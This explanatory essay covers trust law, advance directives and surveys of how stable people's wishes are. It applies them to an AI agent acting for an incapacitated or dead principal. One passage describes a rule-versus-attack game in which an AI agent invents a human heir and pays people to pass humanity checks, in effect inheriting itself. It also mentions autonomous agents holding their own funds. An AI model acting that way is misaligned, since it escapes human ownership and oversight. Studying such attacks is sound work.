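If Ana died, her agent's authority would end once it had notice of her death, but she could still control what happened to her money for decades through a will or a trust. An executor collects a dead person's property, pays the debts and distributes the rest as the will directs, usually within a year or two. A trust can last much longer. Its creator, the settlor, transfers property to a trustee, who must use it for the people or causes the settlor chose. Executors and trustees must be loyal and careful and keep accounts, and a court can remove them or make them repay losses they caused.

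Suppose Ana's will left £150,000 in trust for her brother, with an instruction to pay his care home £500 a month. The trustee would clearly have authority to keep paying. But if the fees rose to £900, Ana could not raise the payment, and the trustee might have no power to pay more. Courts and legislatures have dealt with this problem partly by limiting how long the dead can control property and partly by letting judges change their instructions.

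### How long a dead person's instructions can last

Some instructions in a trust are invalid from the start. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most US states have adopted in some form, a trust must have a lawful and achievable purpose, and its terms must benefit its beneficiaries. An owner can leave her own flat empty for years on a whim, but a court might refuse to enforce a trust that keeps it empty after her death while her brother, the beneficiary, needs the rent.

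The rule against perpetuities limits how far into the future a gift can reach. In its traditional form, a gift fails unless it is certain from the outset that who, if anyone, is entitled to it will be settled no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the gift was made. If Ana left her archive to "the first of my brother's descendants to publish a novel", the gift would fail, because the first such novel might be published 200 years later. Hu and Long trace the rule to a fear that the dead would govern indefinitely (*Afterlife Delegation Protocol*).

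Charitable trusts can last forever, so people sometimes argue about whether an eccentric gift is charitable. CALI's *Creation and Modification of Charitable Trusts* reprints a Texas case about a man who wanted his money to grow until it could make every adult American a millionaire, which he estimated would take more than three centuries. The state's attorney general argued that he had a general charitable intent. The appeals court held that giving money to everyone regardless of need isn't charity, so the gift failed under the rule against perpetuities.

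Several US states, including South Dakota and Delaware, have since abolished the rule for most trusts, and others now allow trusts to last for hundreds of years. The main reason was tax. A 1986 federal tax on gifts that skip a generation exempted a fixed amount per person, and a family could keep that exemption for as long as its trust lasted, so states that allowed perpetual trusts attracted the business. A judge's power to change a trust matters more in those states, since the trust may never end on its own.

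### When a court can change the instructions

Section 412 of the Code, which Massachusetts adopted as *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 412*, lets a court modify or end a trust if, because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, doing so would further the trust's purposes. As far as practicable, the court must follow what the settlor would probably have wanted. It can also change administrative terms that have become wasteful or impracticable. A judge could therefore raise the payment to £900 if Ana had not foreseen the increase and her purpose was to keep her brother in care. (English courts have different and generally narrower powers.)

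This is close to the rule of doing what the principal would now want, except that a judge guesses what that is and the trustee has to supply the evidence. The Code doesn't require a trustee who learns of such circumstances to go to court, but the Restatement of Trusts does, at least in serious cases. The Restatement seems the better model for an AI agent, which may be the first to notice that an invoice has gone up.

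For charities, courts have a further power called cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Lopez (2009), in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux*, explains that under the older doctrine of deviation a court changes only how the trustee pursues the trust's purpose, whereas under cy-près it replaces the purpose itself. Courts have often confused the two. Traditionally, a court could use cy-près only if the original purpose had become illegal, impossible or impracticable and the donor had wished to support charity generally, not only the named cause.

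Section 413 of the Code relaxed these conditions. A court may now also act if the purpose has become "wasteful" (Maine Legislature, *§413. Cy pres*). The Code presumes that the donor had a general charitable intent, and the new use need only be consistent with the donor's charitable purposes. Its drafters thought that most donors would rather their money went to another charity than have the gift fail. Lopez thinks this presumption favours the public interest too heavily over the donor, and would instead presume that the donor cared about the specific cause.

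### The Barnes Foundation and the Buck Trust

Albert Barnes, a Philadelphia businessman who died in 1951, set up a foundation in suburban Merion to teach art and required it to keep his paintings as he had hung them. The foundation spent the last of its endowment in 1998, and in 2002 it asked a court to let it move the gallery to central Philadelphia. According to Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood*, Judge Stanley Ott would allow the move only if it was the least drastic departure from Barnes's wishes, and he told the foundation to find out how much it could raise by selling art it did not display. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Court Ruling Could Influence Restrictions Donors Place on Bequests* reports that in December 2004 he found "no viable alternative" to moving. WHYY's *Barnes move leaves tangled legal legacy, lingering hard feelings* explains that Ott treated the move as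 a change in how the foundation carried out its mission, so he applied the doctrine of deviation rather than cy-près.

It is debatable whether the move was necessary. Three local foundations had promised to help raise $150 million if the gallery moved, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004). Staying in Merion looked hopeless partly because the rescue money depended on leaving. But an estates lawyer quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A lawyerly assessment of breaking Barnes' trust* (2010) thought nobody could have worked with the restrictions Barnes imposed.

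It was also hard for anyone to argue Barnes's side. Jay Raymond, a former student, wanted to show that the move would violate the foundation's mission, but he never obtained standing, the legal right to be heard. The state attorney general's office is supposed to protect charitable trusts, yet Ott criticised its lawyer for "cheerleading" for the foundation's plans, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. In 2023 the same court let the foundation lend paintings and temporarily rearrange them, again apparently with no opponent who had standing, according to ARCS's *The Barnes Foundation can lend its artwork, court rules*. A judge can only weigh a dead person's wishes properly if somebody presents them. An AI agent with years of its principal's letters could help present those wishes, even if it had no authority to decide anything.

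Beryl Buck's bequest had the opposite problem of too much money. When she died in 1975, she left oil company shares worth roughly $10 million for charitable purposes in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the country. Shell bought the company in 1979, and by the mid-1980s the fund held more than $300 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. In 1986 a California judge refused, ruling that a court could not use cy-près merely because the money would do more good elsewhere, and the foundation gave up its role. Under Section 413 the foundation could have argued that the restriction was wasteful, though Marin still had poor residents and useful projects to pay for.

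Barnes's instructions threatened the institution he had founded, while Buck's could still be carried out and were only a poor use of money by other people's standards. If Ana's firm had closed, her paper order would resemble Barnes's instructions. If the firm were still printing and the agent merely thought the money would be better spent on marketing, the order would be closer to Buck's, and the agent should buy the paper.

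### Kafka and Max Brod

Franz Kafka died in 1924, leaving notes that asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts unread. Brod published them instead, including *The Trial*, and few people now wish he had obeyed. Hu and Long write in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* that a faithful agent would have burned the manuscripts.

The Kafka case shows that obeying a clear and recent instruction can destroy something irreplaceable. But it doesn't establish that Kafka had changed his mind, and readers got most of the benefit. Brod later wrote that he had told Kafka he would refuse. If so, Kafka may not have fully meant the request, since he could have asked someone else. But Brod had an obvious interest in telling the story that way.

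Brod's decision is also famous because the books were great. Nobody celebrates an executor who published a friend's dull diaries, or letters that humiliated the friend's family. A rule that let agents disobey whenever they expected a better result would allow what those executors did too. A more modest lesson is that an agent should delay an irreversible act when it has serious doubts and can ask someone with authority. Brod could have kept the papers for a year and burned them later, but he could not have recovered them once they were burned.

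### Software that nobody can stop

Max Brod could refuse to burn Kafka's papers because Kafka depended on him to do it. People can now remove that dependence with a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain. Many computers keep identical copies of the program and run it whenever someone sends it a valid request, so no single operator can switch it off.

Developers can still build in control. They might write a pause function that works only with an administrator's key, or have users go through a "proxy", a small program that passes requests to a second program, which the administrator can replace. Without these features, no key gives anyone special power over the program. Developers can't add a proxy later, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink*.

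Tornado Cash was a service for hiding where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposited, say, 100 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into a shared pool and received a secret key. Anyone with the key could later withdraw 100 ether to a different account, and if many people were using the pool, outsiders couldn't easily match withdrawals to deposits. The developers could originally change the programs that ran the pools, but in 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, and at least 20 programs became permanently unchangeable, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024).

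In 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued. The law allowed the government to block foreign "property", and the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs weren't property because nobody could own them, control them or exclude anyone from using them. The trial court had compared them to a vending machine, but the Fifth Circuit answered that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. It also noted that the sanctions hadn't stopped the hackers from using Tornado Cash. The court acknowledged the dangers of uncontrollable technology but left any change in the law to Congress. In its *Notice* (2025), the U.S. Department of the Treasury told the trial court that it had taken Tornado Cash off the list that March.

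The decision is narrow. It interpreted one word in a sanctions law, and BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* notes that the court's reasoning would probably not cover software that some group still controls. The decision also did not protect the people behind the software, two of whose developers US prosecutors had already charged with crimes.

Enough people acting together can also stop a program that no individual controls. The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum. In June 2016 someone used a flaw in its code to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth over $50 million. The code delayed the thief's access to the money for several weeks. In July most of the network's users adopted new software that moved the ether to a program from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused because they thought nobody should rewrite the record,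 and their version of the network survives as Ethereum Classic. Hu and Fangting cite the episode to show how much it took to halt one rogue program. Users are unlikely to go that far over one family's care-home fees.

If Ana had put her brother's £500 a month into a program with no administrator, she would have protected him from a dishonest trustee. But if he moved, the program would keep paying his old home. If that home still existed and was in its jurisdiction, a court could order the home to pass the money on, but the court couldn't change the program.

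### A rule of inheritance for AI agents

A payment program of this kind only follows fixed steps, but an AI agent on a blockchain could make new decisions after its owner's death. In one real experiment, Spore.fun, agents have held their own funds since 2024. Hu and Fangting's fictional standard would require every such agent to have a human owner and a designated heir. They tested it over six stages, using language models to help them play both a team that wrote rules and a team that attacked those rules.

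| Rule | Attack |
|---|---|
| Whoever holds the private key owns the agent. | The owner dies, and the agent carries on with nobody in charge. |
| A named heir takes over on proof of death. If none does, verified humans vote for a new owner, and failing that the agent passes to a common body. | Criminals bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, hide a real death so that they can keep using the agent, or kill the owner. |
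| Several independent witnesses must confirm a death, the owner has time to object, transfers take effect only after a delay, and heirs must pass stricter checks that they are human. | The agent invents a human heir, hires people to pass the checks for it, and in effect inherits itself. |

The game never reached a stable set of rules, since each stricter check made a verified human identity more valuable and so more worth faking. Such a game is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't prove that no workable rule exists. Probate, the legal process for settling an estate, is still useful despite forged wills and heirs who commit murder, because most people don't try either. The value of a rule depends on how often attacks would succeed and how much harm they would do, and a game with invented attackers can't measure that. The standard would also be voluntary, so the people most likely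 to abandon an agent could ignore it.

### Proving that someone has died

A principal can't confirm her own death, so *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* proposes letting anyone who puts down a deposit claim that she has died. Official registries, witnesses she chose, and a long silence from her all count as evidence, weighted as she specified in her will. The stronger the evidence, the less time others have to challenge the claim. Any authenticated sign of life from her, such as a message signed with her private key, defeats the claim, and the claimant loses the deposit.

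Hu and Long give a sign of life this priority because starting a dead person's agent late does less harm than overruling someone who is still alive. This seems right, but a signature proves only that someone has used the key. A relative who kept Ana's phone could go on signing as her for years, and any permission that was supposed to end at her death would stay in force.

From April Ana is alive but can't sign anything, so a system that counted missed check-ins would treat her silence as growing evidence that she was dead. The design lets guardians suspend the process for someone who is incapacitated, but Ana may not have a guardian for months. A hospital record or a call to her next of kin would be much better evidence. Hu and Long admit that the system would eventually declare some missing people dead by mistake, and that money payable on death gives somebody a motive for murder.

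### What people ask a posthumous agent to do

Hu and Long also built a website on which an AI interviewer helps people draft instructions for an agent that would act after their death. They recruited people of different faiths and have reported four early observations:

- One participant wanted the agent to maintain their social media photos for ever and retouch the bad ones, so as not to "look worse dead than I did alive".
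- Among participants from Chinese families that venerate their ancestors, one wanted the agent to bless the grandchildren each year at the Qingming festival, while the grandchildren sent it money to pay for its computing.
- Some Buddhists wanted the agent to go on giving to others and earning merit in their name, although their tradition teaches people to let go.
- Some Christians would let the agent speak about them but never as them. One asked whether it could keep making amends for a wrong after they died.

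These anecdotes come from an unfinished study, so they can't show how common any of these wishes is, and neither project shows how many agents have outlived their owners. But they suggest that people want things an executor would struggle to interpret in 50 years. For example, what counts as a bad photo may change, and the agent would have nobody to ask. The interviewer also looks for contradictions, such as forbidding the agent to spend money while giving it duties that cost money, and can raise them with the author.

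### Whether an executor should be able to refuse

Human executors sometimes soften a harmful instruction, and Hu and Long call the trust people had to place in them a "safety valve". An executor with that freedom can also steal, favour one relative, or ignore a sensible instruction because it is tiresome. A court can correct this only if somebody notices and has the right to complain, as the Barnes litigation showed. Someone who distrusts her family may reasonably prefer a machine that does exactly what she wrote.

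Putting certainty first, though, means the machine would also carry out her mistakes. The choice depends on whether executors betray good instructions more often than circumstances make those instructions harmful, and neither Brod's case nor the Barnes case shows which is more common. The choice also depends on the instruction. Little can go wrong with a fixed gift of £10,000 within a month of death, but a plan to support a sick brother for 20 years will almost certainly need changes.

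Trust law offers a compromise: the person who carries out the instruction can't rewrite it alone. The Barnes trustees had to convince a judge, whereas Brod decided to publish without answering to anyone. An AI agent could likewise report that an instruction seems to have failed and leave the change to someone with authority. But the Barnes case took more than two years, and going to court over a £400 rise in monthly fees would be absurd. Ana could avoid most of that expense by stating her purpose in the trust. If it says to "pay for my brother's care" instead of "pay £500 a month", the trustee can pay £900 without the judge's permission that the fixed sum might require.

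## Advance directives in statutes and court cases

A trust can provide for Ana's brother after she dies, but from April she is alive and can't communicate a decision. Medical law handles that situation with advance directives, in which a person who still has capacity records what doctors should do if she loses it. People mostly use them to refuse treatment, such as a blood transfusion or a ventilator. A few countries also let people request euthanasia in advance.

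Like a standing grant, a directive covers future events without fresh approval. But it takes effect only once the patient can no longer revise it, whereas Ana could still change her grants when they took effect. Until then, doctors ask the patient. A directive that refuses treatment also takes authority away from doctors, while Ana's grants give authority to her agent.

### The tests in England's Mental Capacity Act

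Sections 24 to 26 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, contain the rules for an "advance decision" to refuse treatment. A doctor, or a judge if people disagree, has to work through five questions:

1. Did the patient make an advance decision? She must have been at least 18, had capacity and specified the treatment, though everyday language is enough.
2. Is it still valid? It isn't if she withdrew it while she had capacity, if she later gave an attorney power over the same treatment, or if she "has done anything else clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision.
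3. Does it cover this situation? She must now lack capacity, the treatment must be the one she specified, and any circumstances she listed must be present.
4. Has something happened that she didn't foresee? The decision doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe so and to believe that it would have affected her decision.
5. Does the refusal concern life-sustaining treatment? If so, the decision must be in writing, signed and witnessed, with a statement that it applies even if her life is at risk.

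If a patient's advance decision meets the legal requirements, it has the same effect as a refusal she made with capacity at the time of treatment, so doctors can't override it even if they think treatment would be better for her. If it doesn't meet them, somebody must decide in her best interests, and her past wishes are part of the evidence. An unwitnessed letter refusing a ventilator could still influence the result.

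An advance decision doesn't expire unless the person making it sets a date. *Advance Decisions* (Ruck Keene, 2026) describes XB, a man with motor neurone disease who could communicate only by moving his eyes. He refused life-sustaining treatment from the point when he could no longer communicate. The form, downloaded from the internet, had a box marked "valid until", and a professional filled in a date without discussing it with him. People later disagreed about whether he had really consented, and the case reached court only days before that date. By then he was conscious but apparently unable to communicate, so he couldn't make a new decision. The judge found, before the date passed, that he had never agreed to a time limit. An expiry date is a useful prompt to review a grant while the principal can renew it, but once she can't, it ends the grant whether or not she would have wanted that.

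### A change of faith

*HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003) was decided before the Act, but Mr Justice Munby dealt with most of the same questions. A young woman known as AE had signed a form refusing blood in all circumstances because she was a Jehovah's Witness. About two years later, she needed a transfusion to survive and couldn't decide for herself. Her father asked the court to allow it. *Revisiting Advance Decision Making under the Mental Capacity Act 2005* (Heywood, 2014) reports evidence that she had given up her faith and become engaged to a Muslim.

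AE had signed a witnessed form refusing the transfusion she later needed. The form purported to be irrevocable, and she had never formally withdrawn it. 39 Essex Chambers' *Advance Decisions* (2012) reports that the judge, Munby, held any restriction on revoking such a refusal void, including a requirement to revoke it in writing. He found that AE had revoked hers by rejecting the faith on which it depended. Even if she hadn't, he thought there was enough doubt about the refusal to allow the transfusion.

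Heywood thinks the evidence for the refusal was stronger than Munby allowed, since the form was detailed and fairly recent and AE had not tried to withdraw it. But the form gave her religion as the reason for the refusal, and people don't always remember to cancel old paperwork when they change their lives. Parliament seems to have accepted this point, since the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* use a former Jehovah's Witness as their example of inconsistent conduct.

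If Ana closed her firm and forgot about the paper order, her conduct would be similar to AE's.

### Words spoken after capacity has gone

Munby left open what should happen if a patient has lost capacity but can still express wishes that conflict with her directive, which he called the "twilight" position. The Act didn't clearly settle the question. Christie (2019), in *Advance decisions, dementia and subsequent inconsistent behaviour*, notes that the first two ways to invalidate a decision require capacity, but the words on inconsistent conduct don't mention it. Ruck Keene points out that counting only conduct before the loss of capacity would be a clear rule, but it could force doctors to withhold treatment from someone begging for it.

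Poole (2021) had to decide such a case, *Re PW*, in an overnight telephone hearing. Mrs W was 80 and had Alzheimer's disease and a bleeding stomach tumour. Her haemoglobin was less than half the normal level, and without a transfusion she could have died at any time. In 2001, as a Jehovah's Witness, she had signed a refusal of blood that was to stay in force until she revoked it in writing. Everyone agreed that she had made it properly and that it covered the transfusion. She had never withdrawn it, so the case depended on whether she had acted inconsistently with it.

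At 3 p.m. on the day of the hearing, Mrs W told a doctor she would accept blood to save her life if it was "clean", meaning free from disease. Half an hour later she refused it. When told she would die, she answered, "In that case, I'll die", and said she had made her peace with Jehovah. The doctor eventually concluded that she lacked capacity, and that she had been thinking in the first conversation but reciting stock phrases in the second.

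Poole held that "done" includes words and that a patient can invalidate a decision by what she does after losing capacity. But the conduct has to be clearly inconsistent with a fixed decision, and something arguably inconsistent is not enough. He ruled that the 2001 refusal was no longer valid, for three main reasons:

- In 2020 Mrs W had given her four children power over most of her medical care, without mentioning the refusal, although she surely knew they were hostile to her religion.
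- Earlier in 2021 she had insisted on removing a "do not resuscitate" notice from her records, again without mentioning blood.
- At 3 p.m. she had said she would accept a transfusion.

He then decided that a transfusion was in her best interests. The terms of the refusal couldn't prevent this because, in the words he quoted from Munby, "an irrevocable advance directive is a contradiction in terms."

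Some of this evidence could support the opposite conclusion. Mrs W had not let her children make decisions about life-sustaining treatment, perhaps because she had already made the one that mattered to her. A person can also want resuscitation and still refuse blood. The doctor had first written that, on balance, she did have capacity to refuse. Poole acknowledged that there was evidence on both sides, and he had no time to collect more. His approach could lead a judge to dismiss a patient's view as recitation if she repeats what she said before, but to credit her with thinking if she departs from it.

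In *Re QQ* (2016), which Ruck Keene also discusses, a judge said that a patient's occasional, fleeting statements that she would accept treatment wouldn't have invalidated her advance refusal. That was a side comment, since he had already found that she lacked capacity when she made the refusal.

If Ana recovers some speech in the autumn and is delighted by her audiobook, Poole's approach would let a decision-maker consider this even if she lacked the capacity to renegotiate the licence. But her delight on one afternoon probably wouldn't be enough by itself.

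### A request for euthanasia in the Netherlands

A Dutch case concerned a written request for euthanasia. A request to act is more like Ana's grants than a refusal is. Under Dutch law, a doctor may treat such a document as the patient's request once she can no longer express her will, but no doctor has to carry it out.

Pijnakker's *In vertrouwen* (2022) describes a woman who learned in 2012 that she had Alzheimer's disease. Her mother had spent twelve years in a home with dementia, and the woman wrote in an advance directive that she definitely did not want this for herself. She asked to receive euthanasia once she could no longer live with her husband, but while she was still somewhat competent. In a 2015 revision, she asked for it when she herself thought the time was right, and "at my request".

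She never made that request to her family doctor. At home she often said that she wanted to die and then added, "But not now." Later, when her doctor asked whether she knew what euthanasia was, she said it went too far. After he explained that she might have to enter a nursing home, she said, "OK, maybe then."

In March 2016 she moved into a nursing home, and her husband asked the doctor there to carry out her written request for euthanasia. She wandered at night looking for him, banged on doors and cried for much of the day. She told the carers that she wanted to die, but told the doctor that it wasn't that bad yet. Two independent doctors agreed that euthanasia would meet the legal requirements. On 22 April, the day she died at the age of 74, the doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. The woman flinched when the doctor inserted the drip, then sat up as the drug went in,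 and her family held her while the doctor finished.

The committee that reviews euthanasia cases faulted the doctor because it read the 2015 text as requiring the patient to say when the time had come, which she never did. It also thought the doctor had used the sedative to prevent the patient from resisting, and should have stopped to consider whether her reaction was a refusal. Medical disciplinary tribunals also ruled against the doctor, but a criminal court cleared her.

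The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld that acquittal. It allowed doctors to interpret a written request using both its wording and other evidence of what the patient meant. The request must specifically cover advanced dementia, and the patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The patient's later words or behaviour can rule out euthanasia, for instance by showing that their condition isn't the one they described. The court also accepted that a doctor who expects irrational or unpredictable behaviour may have reason to give medication beforehand. NRC's *Wilsverklaring krijgt meer gewicht bij euthanasie* (2020) reported that the review committees had adopted the court's approach by November 2020.

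In *Wenn der Todeswunsch widerrufen wird*, Tolmein (2020) thought the ruling made euthanasia considerably easier for people with dementia. In a debate in the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2020), a member of a conservative Christian party objected that someone else was now deciding for people who couldn't make clear whether they wanted to die. Mijnssen (2020), a former vice-president of the Supreme Court, and a colleague replied in the newspaper article *Euthanasie is juist niet het doden van een weerloze patient* that the doctor should be guided by what the patient, while capable, had said she would find unbearable.

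That reply is reasonable when the text is clear, but this woman had apparently reserved the timing for herself. If she meant that literally, her request became useless once dementia prevented her from choosing the time. If she only assumed that she would still be able to choose, the doctor was right to look at her broader purpose. Pijnakker thinks the committee should have considered whether her flinch was a reflex, and left more of that judgment to the doctor. This is a fair point about the drip, but it doesn't address her earlier remarks that it was too soon, and the sedative made it harder to learn more from her.

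Instructions to software could easily contain a similar drafting fault. If Ana had told her agent to pay for a move to a better care home "when I think my brother is ready", nobody could have met that condition after April.

### Directives against one's own later refusal

Some psychiatric patients want doctors to ignore their later objections. A man with bipolar disorder may know that when he becomes manic he feels wonderful, spends his savings and refuses to go to hospital. In a self-binding or "Ulysses" directive, he asks his doctors to admit him anyway. The name comes from Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to disregard his orders while the Sirens sang.

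English law doesn't enforce a directive that asks for treatment, because an advance decision can only refuse it. A judge in one case would also have struck out a woman's instruction to disregard any later behaviour that seemed to contradict her advance decision. English doctors can treat some patients without consent, but their power to do so comes from mental health law and not from the patient's instruction.

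Dutch law has recognised self-binding directives since 2008, and the rules now form part of the compulsory mental health care act that took effect in 2020. It attaches several safeguards:

- The author must be at least 16 and have capacity, and must write the directive with the clinician responsible for his care.
- An independent doctor must confirm that he had capacity.
- The directive must describe the circumstances that call for compulsory care, what care he accepts and for how long.
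- The care must be needed to prevent serious harm.
- When those circumstances arise, a court must authorise the care.

The court's involvement matters most because a psychiatrist could mistake ordinary anger or happiness for mania, and under the directive, staff are supposed to discount the patient's protest. Court review also takes time, and the delay can be harmful if he is emptying his bank account that week.

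The gambler who told his agent to keep his savings locked on Saturday nights has none of this protection. An agent could copy some of it by asking him to set an end time, such as Monday morning, and to name a friend who can release the money in an emergency. The agent shouldn't treat his wish to unlock the savings as proof that he is in no state to decide.

### Revocation without capacity

Other laws let a patient revoke a directive even when she can no longer make a valid decision. In Texas, she can do so at any time, whatever her mental state or competency, so a confused "keep me alive" is enough to revoke a refusal of life support. The argument for the rule is that treatment, unlike death, leaves room for another decision later. But a patient who dreaded spending years on a machine may end up doing so because of a sentence she didn't understand.

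Canada's federal law on medical assistance in dying addresses the problem in the Dutch case. An approved patient whose death is reasonably foreseeable and who risks losing capacity can agree in advance to receive the drugs on a set date. If she has lost capacity but refuses or resists through words, sounds or gestures, the clinician must not go ahead. An involuntary reaction to being touched, such as a flinch at a needle, doesn't count. Under a rule like this, the woman's "not yet" would probably have stopped the Dutch doctor, though people could still have argued about why she sat up.

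Quebec went further and on 30 October 2024 began accepting advance requests for assistance in dying from people with illnesses such as Alzheimer's, who may not qualify for assistance until years after losing capacity. The person making the request has to describe the symptoms that should lead to assistance. A later refusal still prevents assistance, but clinicians have to distinguish refusal from resistance to care caused by the illness. The federal criminal code made no exception for such requests when the scheme began, so Quebec told its prosecutors not to charge doctors who followed the provincial rules.

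These laws make it easier to stop an irreversible act than to start one. An AI agent could follow the same principle if Ana could barely speak but shook her head whenever somebody mentioned the studio. Shaking her head might not be a valid revocation, but it would be a good reason for the agent not to send the next batch.

### Who has to resolve the doubt

In *HE*, Munby put the burden of proof on whoever relied on the directive. If life was at stake, that person needed clear and convincing evidence that the directive was still valid, and any doubt favoured keeping the patient alive. Heywood objects that this treats every directive as invalid until someone proves otherwise, and would put the burden on whoever challenges the directive. English judges have since moved in that direction. In Mrs W's case, Poole required the hospital to show, on the balance of probabilities, that her refusal was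 no longer valid. In *Re AB* (2025), he added that anyone who alleges forgery or undue influence must give reasonable grounds.

However, Ruck Keene explains that if there is a proper reason to doubt whether the author had capacity when she made the decision, those relying on it, rather than the challenger, may have to show that she did.

The rules on doctors' liability also favour treatment. A doctor who treats a patient is protected unless satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal exists, while one who withholds treatment needs a reasonable belief that it does. An unsure doctor will therefore usually treat. But uncertainty doesn't excuse a doctor from investigating. Poole advised doctors to ask family and friends whether the patient had changed her mind, since the document alone seldom shows this. In another case, a hospital fed Brenda Grant artificially for 22 months against her advance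 decision and later paid her family £45,000 in a settlement.

Court judgments can't show how often directives go out of date, because nobody goes to court over a directive that everyone accepts. Advance decisions are also uncommon. Christie cites a 2012 survey in which fewer than 5% of people in Britain had a living will. The cases that reach a judge often involve a divided family or a patient close to death, and a small number of such cases can't establish how many people with dementia change their minds. Repeated surveys of the same people are better evidence for that.

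The medical default doesn't fit commercial tasks well either. Judges can resolve doubt by keeping the patient alive, but neither stopping nor continuing is the safe choice for all three of Ana's grants. Some commercial mistakes are also easier to correct. A wrong paper order would cost at most £20,000, which the firm might partly recover by selling the paper.

The Act's rule for the period before a court decides is easier to copy. Doctors may give life-sustaining treatment, or prevent a serious deterioration, while someone seeks a ruling on an apparent refusal. In *Re AB*, Poole criticised a hospital for failing to bring its doubts about an advance decision to court promptly, and said the temporary permission to treat did not justify delay. Holding back Ana's recordings until a successor can decide is a similar temporary measure, so her agent should start looking for a successor in April.

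## Surveys of how stable people's instructions are

Researchers measure how often people change their minds by asking the same people the same question more than once. Nearly all of these studies have asked about medical care near the end of life. Their results bear on how likely Ana is to still want what she once asked for, and on how strictly she would want her agent to follow her words if she doesn't. Any rule for the agent depends on both.

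### How often people change their minds

Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies that reported either the share of patients whose preferences stayed the same over time or the share of preferences that did. In 17 of them, that share was above 70%. The studies differed too much in their methods and follow-up times to calculate an average.

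A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), gives a very different impression. It covered 25 more recent studies with 5,711 patients, and in 10 of those studies at least half the patients changed a goal or preference. Follow-up ranged from an immediate second interview to six years, and lasted at least six months in 13 studies.

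Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change, even if she later changed back, so interviewing patients more often will raise the count. Suppose one patient in ten gives a new answer at each interview after the first. After two interviews, 10% would have changed. After seven, about 47% would have changed at least once, if the changes were independent. Among the 15 best studies, the share of unstable patients was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra interview, while the length of follow-up made no significant difference. In one study that interviewed patients only twice in six years, fewer than a quarter had changed their goals.

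Ana's agent needs to know whether her last instruction is out of date today, not whether she ever wavered, and the older review's way of counting comes closer to measuring that. A changed answer may also reflect how someone felt at the time more than a change of mind. Murali and colleagues mention a study that asked dying patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and emotions.

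The newer figures contain errors in both directions. If a study reported several rates of change, the reviewers used the highest, which pushes the figures up. But a few studies counted patients who dropped out as stable, which pushes the figures down, and very sick patients are especially likely to drop out. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a study of frail older people, the sample fell from 82 to 64 within 12 weeks. Researchers also know least about people in Ana's condition, for whom the question of stability matters most, because they can't interview them again.

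### Which wishes last

Auriemma and colleagues found that wishes to forgo treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it. Preferences were also more stable among people with more education and people who had planned their care in advance. Seriously ill patients had more stable preferences than older people without a serious illness, perhaps because they no longer had to guess what illness would be like.

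Murali and colleagues found no clear evidence that advance planning makes a patient's wishes more stable, and none of the studies that checked found an effect of age or gender. Changes in health, mood and understanding of the prognosis mattered more. Patients with a recent hospital stay were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home, for example, and those who felt hopeless were more likely to start putting quality of life ahead of length. Preferences about where to die changed most among patients who began without a clear one and least among those who wanted to die at home.

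The evidence is mixed on whether broad aims last longer than detailed instructions. If they do, Ana has another reason to write "pay for my brother's care" instead of naming a sum. Over 24 weeks, at least 80% of the frail older people rated the importance of five aims consistently, including comfort and independence. But only 61% did so for extending life, which is just as broad. Murali and colleagues found no difference in stability between general goals and specific treatment choices.

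### How much leeway people would give

Someone can hold a firm wish and still not want others to follow it rigidly. Sehgal and colleagues (1992), in *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, asked 150 patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway a doctor and a surrogate (the person deciding for the patient) should have to override that answer in the patient's best interests:

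- 39% would give no leeway
- 19% would give a little
- 11% would give a lot
- 31% would give complete leeway.

The two largest groups wanted opposite things, so any default would be badly wrong for many of these patients. Following every instruction exactly would suit the 39% but go against the wishes of the 31%, who were happy for someone else to ignore the instruction they had given.

*How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 503 people aged 50 or over in Michigan about dementia research. Participants imagined being unable to decide for themselves, then said whether they would want to join each of four studies and how freely a close relative could override their answer.

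| Imagined study | Would want to take part | Some leeway | Complete leeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of a new drug | 92% | 55.1% | 15.5% |
| Lumbar puncture for a diagnostic test | 84% | 54.5% | 14.5% |
| Vaccine trial | 55% | 52.3% | 9.1% |
| Early gene-transfer trial | 48% | 47.3% | 9.7% |

People were more willing to let a relative overrule their "yes" than their "no". Depending on the study, 74–81% of those who wanted to take part in a drug trial would let a relative keep them out, but only 36–43% of those who did not want to take part would let a relative enrol them. Ana's three grants are all a kind of "yes", so if she resembled these people, she would probably mind less if someone held back an authorized delivery than if someone made one she had forbidden. But stopping her brother's fees would harm someone other than Ana, and keeping a relative out of a drug trial does no comparable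 harm to a third party.

Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to a day of expert talks and discussion. Those participants' willingness to give leeway held steady or rose, so these opinions were not just first reactions.

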